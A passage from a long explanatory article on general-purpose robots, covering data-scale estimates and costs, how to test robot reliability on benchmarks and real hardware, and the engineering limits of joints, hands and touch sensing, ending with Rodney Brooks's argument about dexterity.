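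3. Take the largest robot dataset reported so far. Goldberg puts it at about one year, which matches the 10,000 hours for π0.
4. Assume that a general-purpose robot needs as many years of data as a chatbot.
5. Divide the total by the rate of collection. At about one year of data per year, the robot will be ready in 100,000 years.

Goldberg credits the conversion in the second step to a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. *LLMersion* (2026), a paper on language-learning software, puts silent reading speed at 3.97 words, or about 5.3 tokens, a second. At that speed, 100,000 years of nonstop reading would cover about 17 trillion tokens, a plausible amount of training text for a large model.

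Estimates of reading time depend on how many hours a day the reader is assumed to read. *Machine-assisted quantitizing designs* (2023) estimates that 361 billion words would take 13,000 years to read at eight hours a day, 250 days a year. Someone who read without stopping would finish in about 3,000 years.

A bigger problem is that the fourth step treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of movement. How fast people read has little to do with how much a model learns. At the slower speed of reading aloud, about 3.05 words a second, the same text would take 130,000 years instead of 100,000, but a model trained on it would learn the same things.

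*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post that replies to Goldberg's argument, compares tokens instead of reading time. It assumes that a robot's camera records ten frames a second and that each frame supplies one useful token. At that rate, one robot would need about 6,300 years to collect 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. The post raises this to 70,000 years because no robot does something useful every second. But these estimates depend heavily on the number of useful tokens per frame, and the post notes that each image really becomes hundreds of tokens. If 100 of them were useful, the 6,300 years would shrink to 63, or about 555,000 hours, and Generalist would already have nearly that much data.

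The post then divides its 70,000 years by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for human video, which leaves about eight months. This estimate is optimistic because, as the author acknowledges, multiplying the savings assumes that simulation and human video fill different gaps in the data. If neither teaches robots how objects behave in their grip, robots will need to collect much more data themselves.

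Goldberg's comparison also leaves out a VLA's pretraining on text and images. Because of that pretraining, the model needs robot data only for what web data doesn't cover. After broad pretraining on robot data, it can learn a new task from even less. Most of Physical Intelligence's household tasks took under nine hours of data, while Xiaomi recorded hundreds of hours for its Lego and towel tasks.

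Goldberg, by contrast, expects robots to need much more data than chatbots because movement is more complex. Nobody yet knows how much would be enough, so 100,000 years shouldn't be read as a forecast. But he is right that chatbots got most of their data almost free, while roboticists pay for nearly every hour of theirs.

### Robots that pay for their own data

Goldberg's solution is to sell robots that do one job well and save the data they produce. He would make them reliable through what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", with software for locating an object, planning a path to it and controlling the motors that engineers can test and replace separately. Learned models would handle the parts that are too varied to program. The saved data would then improve the models and help them learn similar tasks. He accepts that models trained end to end will eventually do better, but thinks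 investors may not wait that long.

His main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort packages. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. Over four years, the machines, which customers paid for, sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data. If those are years of round-the-clock work, that is about 193,000 hours, nearly twenty times the amount used to train π0.

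The data collected this way lacks variety. The packages differ, but the job and its surroundings hardly change, and a robot can't learn to fold shirts from 193,000 hours of sorting parcels. Ambi did use its sorting data to help develop a machine that stacks packages, which Goldberg describes as a very different skill, but both jobs involve gripping parcels in a warehouse. Digit faces the same limit, since its best-documented work is moving totes. Selling robots for narrow jobs can fund data collection, but reaching household work this way would require a long series of jobs, each similar enough to the last for the data to help and useful enough for someone to buy the robot.

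### What more data has achieved

Xiaomi tested whether extra data helps real robots. It trained versions of a model with about 5 billion parameters on different shares of about 20,000 hours of gripper recordings. Each version then received the same training on robot data and attempted four chores, including putting away shoes and tidying a sofa. The robot data included these chores, but in other rooms and with other objects.

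Without any gripper data, the model succeeded 26% of the time. Success rose to 53% with about 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. On the shoe task alone, success rose from zero to 75%. Prediction error, the difference between the model's movements and those in recordings it had not seen, also fell. Doubling the model's size helped less, raising success from 75% to 79% with all 20,000 hours.

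But the benefit of extra data was shrinking. If every further doubling added six percentage points, as the last one did, reaching 99% would take four more doublings, to 320,000 hours. Xiaomi didn't run this comparison on its full 100,000 hours, so it is unclear how much the other 80,000 added. As of August 2026, *XPolicyLab* (2026) lists the company's model second on RoboDojo, a difficult set of simulated tasks. The model succeeded 13.9% of the time, about twice as often as π0.5 but far too rarely for unattended work.

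Generalist found that prediction error falls in a regular way as the training data grows:

L(D) = (Dc / D)^α

Here L is the model's error on a new task after some training on that task, and D is the number of recorded movements in the earlier, general training. Dc and α are constants that Generalist estimates for each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, to take a made-up value, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. A formula like this lets a company estimate how much data it needs before paying anyone to collect it.

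A computer can calculate prediction error without running a robot, but the error is an imperfect guide to success. A policy that reaches for a jar from the left when the demonstrator went right has a large error but may still open the jar. Another policy may match the demonstrator almost perfectly and still fail because it closes its fingers a few millimetres from the lid. Generalist therefore also ran blind tests on real robots, in which more general training data again led to higher success rates. Success rates reached up to 99% on some tasks, but only when Generalist added more than 550 hours of data for the particular task.

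With GEN-1, Generalist reported 99% after about one hour of robot data per task. It compared three versions on the same tasks:

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These are real tasks, and one robot folded 200 boxes in a row without help. But the extra data probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Generalist's dataset had not quite doubled since GEN-0, while the average failure rate on these tasks fell from 36% to 1%. The company had also changed its training methods, added reinforcement learning and improved how the model runs on the robot. It says other tasks have not reached 99% success, and some would need an even higher rate to be useful.

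In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Across ten short tasks, it succeeded 59% of the time, rising to 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. Both rates are too low for a factory, but the model needed very little new data to reach them.

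Google found with RT-1 that variety in training data matters more than volume, and Generalist reached the same conclusion with a dataset hundreds of times larger.

### Learning from human video

Human video could supply that variety cheaply if robots can learn from it. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (Physical Intelligence, December 2025) explores how the ability to use human video emerges as robot models scale up. If the ability depends on scale, a developer would first need a model trained on a wide range of robot data, and could then use human video to extend it to new objects and rooms. Large companies would benefit more from this than small laboratories.

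GEN-1.5 provides some evidence that transfer is possible. Generalist reports that in some cases a person can do a task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras and the robot can repeat it immediately, but it gives no success rate for this. Its 59% figure is based on demonstrations made with hand-held grippers or the robot itself, and these are much easier for a robot to copy than bare-handed ones.

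### The cost of a million hours

Suppose a company wants a million hours of teleoperated data in one year. An operator who works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, works 2,000 hours. If every hour of work produces an hour of data, the company needs 500 operators. It also needs 500 robots if operators work in one shift a day, or 250 if they work in two. Labour would cost $20 million at an assumed rate of $20 an hour, or $5 million at $5 an hour.

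In practice, operators take breaks, put objects back in place and discard bad recordings. If half their time produces usable data, the company needs 1,000 operators and, with two shifts, 500 robots. At $20 an hour, wages double to $40 million. The 500 humanoids would add about $15 million at $29,600 each, the average price implied by IDC's figures. Using hand-held grippers instead would avoid the cost of the robots but not the wages.

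The same arithmetic makes Goldberg's gap look less hopeless. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, or one year's work for roughly 440,000 operators if none of their time is wasted. At $20 an hour, their wages would be about $17.5 billion. No company is likely to spend that much without better evidence that the data would be enough.

Variety in the data would probably cost more than the hours of recording. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* gives a rough guess of about $1 billion for running 1,000 robots for a year and collecting varied data, or $1 million per robot. Wages would account for only about $175,000 of that $1 million, even with an operator at the controls day and night. With 500 operators in one hall, a company could record a million hours of towel folding in a year. But to record how people cook, clean and repair things, it would need access to thousands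 of different homes and workplaces, and grippers or cameras are much easier to send there than humanoids.

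## Testing whether a robot can be left alone

Developers usually report a robot's success rate, but a site manager deciding whether to leave the robot alone needs to know how often someone will have to help it, how long each problem takes to fix, and how its output compares with a person's. Calculating these numbers from a success rate takes only a little arithmetic, but checking whether the rate is accurate takes much longer.

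### From a success rate to a shift

Suppose a robot takes c seconds to move a tote, fails in a share f of its attempts and loses r seconds each time, including the wait for help. If the person who helps also finishes moving the tote, then

totes per hour = 3,600 / (c + f × r)

and the number of interventions per hour is f times that result. The table assumes that c is 60 seconds. It compares a worker on the floor, who takes five minutes to notice the problem, walk over and restart the robot, with a remote operator who takes 30 seconds.

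| Failure rate | Totes per hour, 5-minute recovery | Totes per hour, 30-second recovery | Interventions in eight hours, 5-minute recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 57 | 32 |
| 2% | 55 | 59 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 60 | 0.5 |

A robot that fails 10% of the time but gets remote help moves slightly more totes than one that fails 2% of the time and waits five minutes for each rescue. Quick recovery can make up for a mediocre policy, though it takes about three minutes of an operator's time per hour. Even with quick recovery, the robots are slow. Matching a person who moves a tote every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, would take three of the best robots in the table.

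The usefulness of a reported success rate also depends on how long each recovery takes. If each of Digit's roughly 500 errors at Schaeffler needed a rescue, the recoveries would have taken about 42 hours in total at five minutes each, or about four hours at 30 seconds each.

Physical Intelligence (2026) published figures of this kind from companies that use its models. One of them, Ultra, has robots that pack online orders in customers' warehouses, and a remote team helps when the robots get stuck. Ultra reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, as in another partner's figures, operators were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One operator could in theory look after nearly 28 such robots, but the practical number must be lower because two robots will sometimes need help at once.

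Long jobs need much higher reliability at each step than short ones. If a chore has 50 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of completing all of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 95%. These figures assume that one failed step ruins the job. If the robot still got each step right 99% of the time but noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, it would finish about 78% of the time.

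### What proof costs

Suppose a customer will accept one failure in 1,000 attempts. A robot that failed exactly that often would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 3,000 times in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A tester who sees 3,000 consecutive successes can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. For other small failure rates, the number of consecutive successes required is roughly three divided by the rate.

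At 90 seconds an attempt, 3,000 attempts take 75 hours of robot time, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 attempts, or 119 hours. Even a robot that fails on average once in 2,000 attempts, half the failure rate the customer asked for, has just a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

Few published results come close to this. The PIABOT robot completed 2,283 factory tasks in a shift without an error, which supports a claim of fewer than one failure in about 760 tasks. Generalist's run of 200 boxes in a row supports a claim of fewer than one in 67. Each claim also holds only for conditions like those of the test. Three thousand successes with the same tote on the same shelf reveal little about how the robot would perform with a damaged tote, or at the same shelf in evening sunlight.

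When engineers retrain the policy, they have to start testing again, because training that fixes one mistake can introduce another. Software changes can also introduce new mistakes, but software is much easier to retest. A company can run 3,000 automated tests after every change, spread them over as many computers as it likes, and start each test from an identical state. If one fails, a programmer can replay it exactly. A physical attempt takes 90 seconds however fast the computer is, and someone then has to put the tote back, which never lands in quite the same place. Chatbots' answers also vary, so they need repeated trials too, but another trial often costs less than a cent and breaks nothing.

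A large fleet would remove most of this disadvantage. A hundred robots doing 90-second tasks for customers would complete 3,000 attempts in 45 minutes, and a company could compare a new version with the old one in a day. But customers have to accept the first hundred robots before anyone has that evidence.

### Simulated scores

Simulation would let robot developers test as quickly as software testers do if simulated scores predicted real ones. The most widely reported test of VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm on a table. Kadam and Parsa list several models that score between 97% and 99%. Some of them had no general training on robot data, so LIBERO can no longer measure what such training adds.

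Two modified versions of LIBERO suggest that many high scores come from memorising the scenes. When LIBERO-PRO moved the objects slightly from their training positions, the scores of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero. π0.5 did better but scored only 38% on one group of tasks. LIBERO-Plus varies seven things, including lighting, background and the wording of the instruction. Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. The instruction had little effect on many models, so a model that still succeeds after the instruction is reworded may not be using it.

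Newer models are less fragile, but they still fall far below their headline scores when test conditions change. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared eight models that scored 97% to 99% on LIBERO. On LIBERO-Plus, the same models averaged 49% to 76%. Camera changes remained one of the hardest tests, with success rates of 19% to 60%. A warehouse robot would face much the same problem if someone knocked a camera out of line.

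The size of the drop varies so much between models that ranking them by their scores on tidy scenes can put them in the wrong order. *XPolicyLab* gives results for RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks with a tidy version and a randomised one. FastWAM had the highest success rate on the tidy version, 77.8%, but succeeded only 1.9% of the time on the randomised one. π0.5 fell from 70.7% to 46%.

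Simulation can still be useful for testing. Kadam and Parsa describe SimplerEnv, whose developers matched a simulator to the appearance and control behaviour of particular real robots. Its scores correlated strongly with real-world results. However, each setup must be copied carefully, and a correlation is more useful for choosing between policies than for showing that one fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

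### Independent tests on real robots

Real-world tests are difficult to compare because every laboratory has its own arms, tables and lamps. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a test that anyone can build for about $1,050. It consists of an SO-101, a small 3D-printed arm that costs about $200, inside a photographer's light box. Testers lay a live camera view over a reference photograph to put each object in the right place. A newcomer built a second copy at another site. On five of the test's easier tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 72% of attempts on the original and 68% on the copy.

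Huang and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for each of ten tasks, such as folding a towel, opening a toy oven and stacking blocks, and used them to train seven models. Each model then had five attempts per task. π0.5 did best, succeeding in 54% of its attempts. Changing the colours, objects or numbers in eight of the tasks cut its success rate on them from 55% to 35%. The models often handled a new colour but couldn't count. After training on demonstrations of one or three button presses, no model succeeded when asked for two, four or five.

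These samples are small, so a measured success rate of 54% over 50 attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 67%. A model that failed all five attempts at one task could have a true success rate of up to 45% on that task.

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran 320 trials on the same kind of arm, 20 for each combination of four models and four tasks. They also recorded what happened after a mistake. π0.5 again came first, succeeding in 56% of its trials. It succeeded 95% of the time when moving a pen across the table, but only 10% of the time when it had to put a pink block on a plate and remove the others.

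π0.5 recovered from 8 of the 26 mistakes that Yu and Qiu counted as chances to recover, or 31%. The weakest model recovered from 1 in 31. If a robot had 99% reliability per step and π0.5's rate of recovery, it would finish a 50-step job about 71% of the time. Yu and Qiu also classified the causes of failure. They say that each failed trial has one main cause, but their percentages for π0.5 add up to more than 240%, so the categories must overlap. The counts are still informative: an unstable grasp occurred in 32 of its 35 failures.

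Both studies probably understate what the best robots can do. The SO-101 has loose joints and limited precision, 50 or 100 demonstrations per task is very little data, and neither study included newer systems such as π0.7 or GEN-1. The studies are better evidence of what a small laboratory can achieve with models it can download.

Scores are also low on robots other than the SO-101. RoboDojo, whose simulated tasks were discussed with Xiaomi's data, also has 18 physical tasks for three kinds of two-armed robot. As of August 2026, *XPolicyLab* ranks π0.5 first on the physical tasks, with 23 successes in 180 trials (12.8%). It ranked fifth on the simulated ones. *XPolicyLab* concludes that the cost of physical trials now limits progress more than the cost of simulation.

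Two projects try to make those trials cheaper or fairer. AutoEval resets the scene and judges success automatically, so it can test a robot day and night. Kadam and Parsa report that its scores closely match those of human testers, but Huang and colleagues list only four tasks for it. RoboArena spreads the work across seven institutions with the same kind of robot. Testers choose the tasks and compare two policies without knowing which is which, which makes it hard for a developer to favour its own model. Using more than 600 comparisons, RoboArena ranked the policies more accurately than a single central test did. But a site manager can't tell from a ranking how often the best policy fails.

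### Learning from failures on the job

A robot that fails at work also records exactly the situations its training didn't prepare it for. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe RECAP, the method that Physical Intelligence developed to use those recordings. It has four steps, which engineers can repeat:

1. The robot attempts a task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
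2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the recordings to estimate how many more time steps the robot needs to finish. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. Software uses these estimates to mark each action as better or worse than a threshold for the task.
4. The VLA trains on everything, good and bad, with the mark as an extra piece of text in its input. At work, the robot always receives the "positive" mark.

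The mark depends on an action's advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected:

A = R + V(later) − V(now)

V is minus the estimated number of remaining steps, and R is the reward in between, −1 for each step taken. Suppose the robot is making coffee and the value function estimates 300 steps to go. Fifty steps later it estimates 220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first estimate. If it had fumbled the filter holder and the estimate had risen to 400, the advantage would have been −150. Human corrections always get a positive mark, on the assumption that the expert knew what to do.

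On the hardest tasks, which were making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures. The hourly figure reflects speed as well as reliability. Amin and colleagues also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours straight and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These are long runs for the field. But if each drink took the 200 seconds allowed in the formal tests, the robot would make 234 drinks in 13 hours. Even 234 drinks without a failure would only show that the failure rate was below about one in 78.

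Halving failures is a large gain for one method, but a policy that fails 10% of the time would need almost seven halvings to fail only once in 1,000 attempts. Amin and colleagues found that a single round often helped significantly. A seventh round is much less certain to help as much as the first, because failures become rarer and each one takes longer to collect.

For precise work, Physical Intelligence has tried having robots practise only the difficult part of a task. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA unchanged during practice and adds small networks. An encoder compresses the VLA's internal description of the scene into a short list of numbers, the RL token. A small policy uses this token to adjust the VLA's proposed movements. A critic learns which adjustments lead to success, and training penalises the policy for straying far from the VLA's proposal.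 The robot therefore practises variations on a reasonable attempt, which takes far less time than learning from random movements.

Xu and colleagues tested this on inserting screws, fastening zip ties and plugging in chargers and network cables, some of which require sub-millimetre accuracy. After minutes to a few hours of practice, the robot did the hardest part of a task up to three times faster, and its success rate at inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%. On one part of the tasks, it became faster than expert teleoperators. A factory would still have to reject about one screw in three, but the improvement took only hours of practice on one robot and no new large dataset. *eRLT* (2026), a follow-up, selects information from several layers of the VLA for the token and limits practice to 80 attempts for plugging in a USB connector and 90 for a ribbon cable, with a person available to help.

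Customers' sites can supply this kind of experience too. Weave, another user of Physical Intelligence's models, folds laundry at a laundromat in San Francisco. Adding its recordings to the model's general training halved the number of interventions per load. But frequent retraining makes testing harder. A single robot that works one shift a day and gets a new policy every week will never complete 75 hours of trials on the same version.

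### How to read a demonstration

Most buyers will see a video of a robot long before they see an intervention log. Four questions help in judging one:

- How fast is the playback? At four times normal speed, a robot that needs a minute per tote appears to need 15 seconds. A person or a clock in the frame can give the true speed away.
- How many takes did the company record? A policy that works only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 takes.
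- Was a remote operator involved? Teleoperation is hard to detect from the robot's movements, so the answer has to come from the company or its records. An operator who only steps in occasionally matters too.
- Who set the scene? A robot that sorts packages its maker has chosen and arranged faces an easier job than one that takes whatever arrives.

Ultra's video of its packing shift is fairly good evidence. The robot packs real orders, so customers decided what it had to handle, and the company discloses its remote team and the share of work done autonomously. Because the video is one continuous shot, Ultra could not have cut out failed attempts, but it could have chosen a good shift from among many.

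Figure AI's livestreamed shift of May 2026 is better evidence on the first two questions, because a live broadcast runs at normal speed and the company can't choose its best take. It can't settle the other two, because viewers can't tell whether someone is operating the robot remotely, how much the staff prepared the objects beforehand, or whether a customer's site would supply them in the same way. To answer those questions, Figure would need to publish a log of every intervention, including remote ones, and let an outsider supply the objects.

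The length of a test also matters, but less than it seems to someone watching. A robot that handles one item a minute makes 480 attempts in eight hours. If an outsider confirmed that all 480 succeeded without help, that would support a failure rate below about one in 160, which could still mean up to three interventions a shift.

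## Building a body that can do the work

A robot with a reliable policy can still fail halfway through a shift because a motor overheats, a finger cable frays or the battery runs out. Engineers can't fix these faults by retraining the policy, and stronger parts often add weight or heat that other parts of the body have to handle.

### Joints: torque, shock and heat

Holding a 5-kilogram box at the end of a 60-centimetre arm takes about 29 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder (5 × 9.8 × 0.6). The arm's own weight might add another 12. A motor small enough to fit in the shoulder spins fast but produces little torque, so engineers add gears, which trade speed for torque. The actuators of the research humanoid in *AGILOped* (2025) reach 40 newton-metres with a 36:1 gearbox. A larger motor with a 7:1 gearbox reaches about the same torque but weighs 1.1 kilograms, twice as much.

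High gearing makes a joint worse at absorbing impacts. A gear ratio of N multiplies the motor's torque by N, minus friction, but it also multiplies the motor's reflected inertia by N², as *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) explains. Reflected inertia is the motor's resistance when something outside pushes on the joint. With the same motor, going from 7:1 to 36:1 would multiply this resistance by about 26. When a foot lands, the impact has to spin up the motor through the gears, and the gear teeth carry the load while it does.

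Designers choose between several kinds of drive:

| Drive | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-direct drive | Strong motor with low gearing, typically 5:1 to 15:1 | Yields to impacts and allows fine control of force | Needs high currents, which produce heat |
| Harmonic drive | A flexible toothed ring turns inside a rigid one | High gear ratio with no free play | Wastes energy and needs a separate torque sensor |
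| Roller screw | The motor turns a threaded shaft, which pushes a rod | Large force in a slim shape | Limited travel, and torque changes as the joint bends |
| Hydraulic piston | A pump forces oil into a cylinder | Very high power for its weight | Complicated, and needs more maintenance |

*Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (2025) notes that many humanoids use harmonic drives despite their low efficiency. Hydraulics can also be noisy. PETMAN, an early hydraulic humanoid from Boston Dynamics, was so loud that everyone nearby had to wear hearing protection, according to *Bipedal Humanoid Hardware Design* (2021).

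A roller screw works more like a muscle, pushing or pulling on a joint from one side. Its force is

force = 2π × efficiency × motor torque / lead

where the lead is the distance the rod moves in one turn of the motor. Take a motor that produces 1.1 newton-metres, roughly what the motor behind the 36:1 gearbox has to produce at its peak. With a lead of 5 millimetres and an efficiency of 80%, the rod pushes with about 1,100 newtons. If it acts 4 centimetres from the joint's axis, the torque is 44 newton-metres, much the same as the geared actuator's 40.

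The two designs differ more in how they handle shock and movement. Threaded rollers spread an impact over many lines of contact, while the balls in an ordinary ball screw carry it at small points. But the rod loses leverage as the joint bends, and the torque is halved at 60 degrees from the best angle. Roller screws therefore suit knees, ankles and elbows, which bend through a limited range, while geared rotary drives suit joints that twist, such as shoulders and wrists. Roller screws are also expensive because their threads need very precise grinding.

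Heat limits how long any electric joint can work. Torque rises in proportion to current, but heat in the motor's windings rises with the square of the current. The *AGILOped* actuator can sustain its rated torque of 18 newton-metres. At its 40 newton-metre peak, it produces almost five times as much heat. Used as a shoulder, it could hold the box at arm's length only briefly, if at all.

The wrists of the robot in *FALCON* (2025) overheated quickly, which made it hard to carry more than 2 kilograms per arm. The simulated robot carried more than 3 kilograms per arm with the same policy, because the simulator limited the motors' torque but didn't model their temperature. The real robot could still pull a heavy cart, but that took only short bursts of effort, so a video of a strong pull is poor evidence that a robot can carry boxes all day.

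Designers can build robots that don't overheat. *RAIPAL* (2026) measures how each joint of a humanoid arm heats up and compares the arm's limits with a standard model of human endurance. In that model, people can hold a load indefinitely only if it is below 15% of their maximum strength. In all seven joints, the arm matched or exceeded human endurance across most of the range. The *AGILOped* actuator also does well by this measure, since it can sustain 45% of its peak. Robots overheat mainly when designers save weight by choosing motors that have to work close to their peak.

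### Hands: 22 degrees of freedom and a short life

Most factory robots have suction cups or a two-jawed gripper instead of humanlike fingers. The gripper design, two parallel jaws that open and close, dates from the mid-1960s. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that nobody has yet made jointed fingers with enough strength, robustness and service life for real industrial work.

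Leverage explains much of the difficulty of building a robot hand. Suppose a cable bends a finger by pulling 1 centimetre from the knuckle's axis, and the fingertip is 8 centimetres from that axis. For the fingertip to press with 20 newtons, about the weight of a 2-kilogram bag of flour, the cable must pull with 160 newtons. A hand that grasps something every 20 seconds repeats that pull 1,440 times in an eight-hour shift and about 360,000 times in a working year. Thicker cables and bigger gears would last longer, but they would make the fingers too wide for small spaces.

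Designers can put the motors in the hand or in the forearm. Motors in the hand need only short connections, but they make it heavy and bulky. Tesla has chosen the forearm for the third version of its Optimus robot, according to MeteoWeb's *Tesla Optimus v3* (2026), which relays an account of the company's patents. Cables run through the wrist to a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, compared with about 27 in a human hand. This keeps the hand light, but the cables have to slide and bend whenever the wrist turns. The patents describe ways to guide the cables so that they wear less and one finger's movement doesn't disturb another's. MeteoWeb expects the result to run for thousands of hours without maintenance.

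Tesla's experience so far makes that hard to believe. Drew's *Why Hands Are a Handful for Tesla's Humanoid Robots* reported that in 2025, nearly finished Optimus robots sat unused because they had no hands or lower forearms. By August 2026 Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, but The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September that the hands were still causing production problems. Playtech.ro's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, a Romanian summary of that report, adds that the hand and forearm contain more than 100 screws and other small parts. Workers assemble much of it manually because the automated equipment doesn't always line the parts up correctly.

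Durability is a separate problem from assembly. Some of the touch sensors have failed, so Tesla is developing a "sensing glove" that holds them all and can be replaced without changing the whole hand, according to *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026). The version Tesla intends to sell, which is not the one it is building now, must first pass stricter durability tests, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026).

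These reports rely partly on unnamed sources, but Tesla confirmed the main points in October. On the company's earnings call, an Optimus engineer said that the hand was one of the hardest pieces of hardware and that its custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and unlike skin, they don't heal. Elon Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue and said that the robot must not wear out after a month of use, as Lambert reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). At one grasp every 20 seconds, a robot working one shift per workday would make only about 29,000 grasps in a month.

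The SharpaWave hand that Google DeepMind used with Gemini Robotics 2 also has 22 degrees of freedom, so a pair has 44, compared with 29 joints in the whole body of a Unitree G1. With these hands, the Apollo 2 humanoid can tie knots, but it seals a ziplock bag in only 40% of attempts. This is progress in dexterity, as Parada says, but the announcement doesn't include how many knots a hand can tie before it needs repair, which a buyer would need to know along with the success rate.

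A simpler hand avoids some of these problems. The research firm TrendForce suggested in 2025 that Tesla could follow Agility Robotics and give Optimus hands with fewer degrees of freedom, according to I-Connect007's *Tesla Reportedly Halts Optimus Production*. Agility's Digit loses little from having simpler hands because it only needs to grip totes, but a robot doing housework loses more. When Physical Intelligence attempted Benjie Holson's "Humanoid Olympics", its robot could not turn a dress shirt the right way out because its two-fingered gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, which more training would not have fixed.

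### Touch

A robot can sense contact in several ways. Motor current gives a rough estimate of how hard a joint is pushing, because friction in the gears makes it less accurate. A force sensor in the wrist measures the total force on the hand but doesn't show which finger it comes from. Pressure pads on the fingertips show where contact occurs. In an optical touch sensor, a small camera films the back of a soft pad as objects dent it. The images show the contact in detail, but the sensor can't update faster than the camera's frame rate.

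Brooks cites a 1979 finding that the hairless skin of the human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. A five-by-five pressure pad has 25 sensors. Some of the skin's receptors respond to steady pressure and shape, some to stretching of the skin, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. The slip warning is especially useful because a person can tighten their grip before the object visibly moves. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about stretch and force.

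Giving a robot hand a sense of touch is difficult because the sensors have to sit where the hand wears fastest. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson describes touch sensors as worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras, which have had much longer to develop. Brooks's essay centers on whether robots need better touch sensors.

### Brooks's argument that humanoids won't learn dexterity

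Brooks predicts that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, however much money investors spend on training them. His argument has four premises:

1. Humanoids must match human dexterity, because their makers promise that they can step into any manual job.
2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch and force.
3. A learning system needs data that captures what a skill depends on, in a form it can use.
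4. The data used to train humanoids contains almost no touch.

If all four are true, current training methods will not produce the robots that makers have promised.

Brooks supports the second premise with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. This is good evidence that touch matters to people, though she still lit the match. She could also still feel forces in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, so a robot with no force sensing would have even less sensory information than she had.

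Brooks supports the third premise with the history of machine learning. He argues that engineers had already prepared the data for speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which are often cited as proof that a large enough network can learn anything from raw data. Speech systems typically cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each one into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what listeners need. Image networks kept neighbouring pixels together and looked for the same pattern everywhere in the picture, an idea taken from research on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models divide text into tokens. People have spent a long time learning to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing, but nobody has an equivalent way to store and replay touch.

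This history suggests, but doesn't prove, that touch needs the same treatment. Newer image models build in less structure than the ones Brooks describes and still perform well when they have enough data. The fourth premise is better supported. Figure AI said in 2025 that it would teach its robots new skills from video of people, and Tesla had moved toward the same approach. Brooks does cite work at MIT on richer data, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached and feels the forces on the hand's joints while controlling it.

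Brooks also doubts that companies are teaching robots the right thing. He suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go, whereas a typical policy works only from what the robot senses now. He predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't make humanoids.

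Three months after the essay, Physical Intelligence published its results on Holson's tasks. The tasks are a useful test because Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, designed them around the same weaknesses: no force feedback at the wrists, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. IEEE Spectrum's *humanoid robot olympics* explains his reasoning. According to Scientific American, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, without force sensors.

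The robot could do this because a camera on each wrist shows what happens at the fingers. The gripper's rubber pads bend when it closes, and the bread sinks when the knife presses on it. A policy can learn from hundreds of demonstrations how much bending goes with a good result. Holson had expected the key and the peanut butter to require force sensing, and he has since cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

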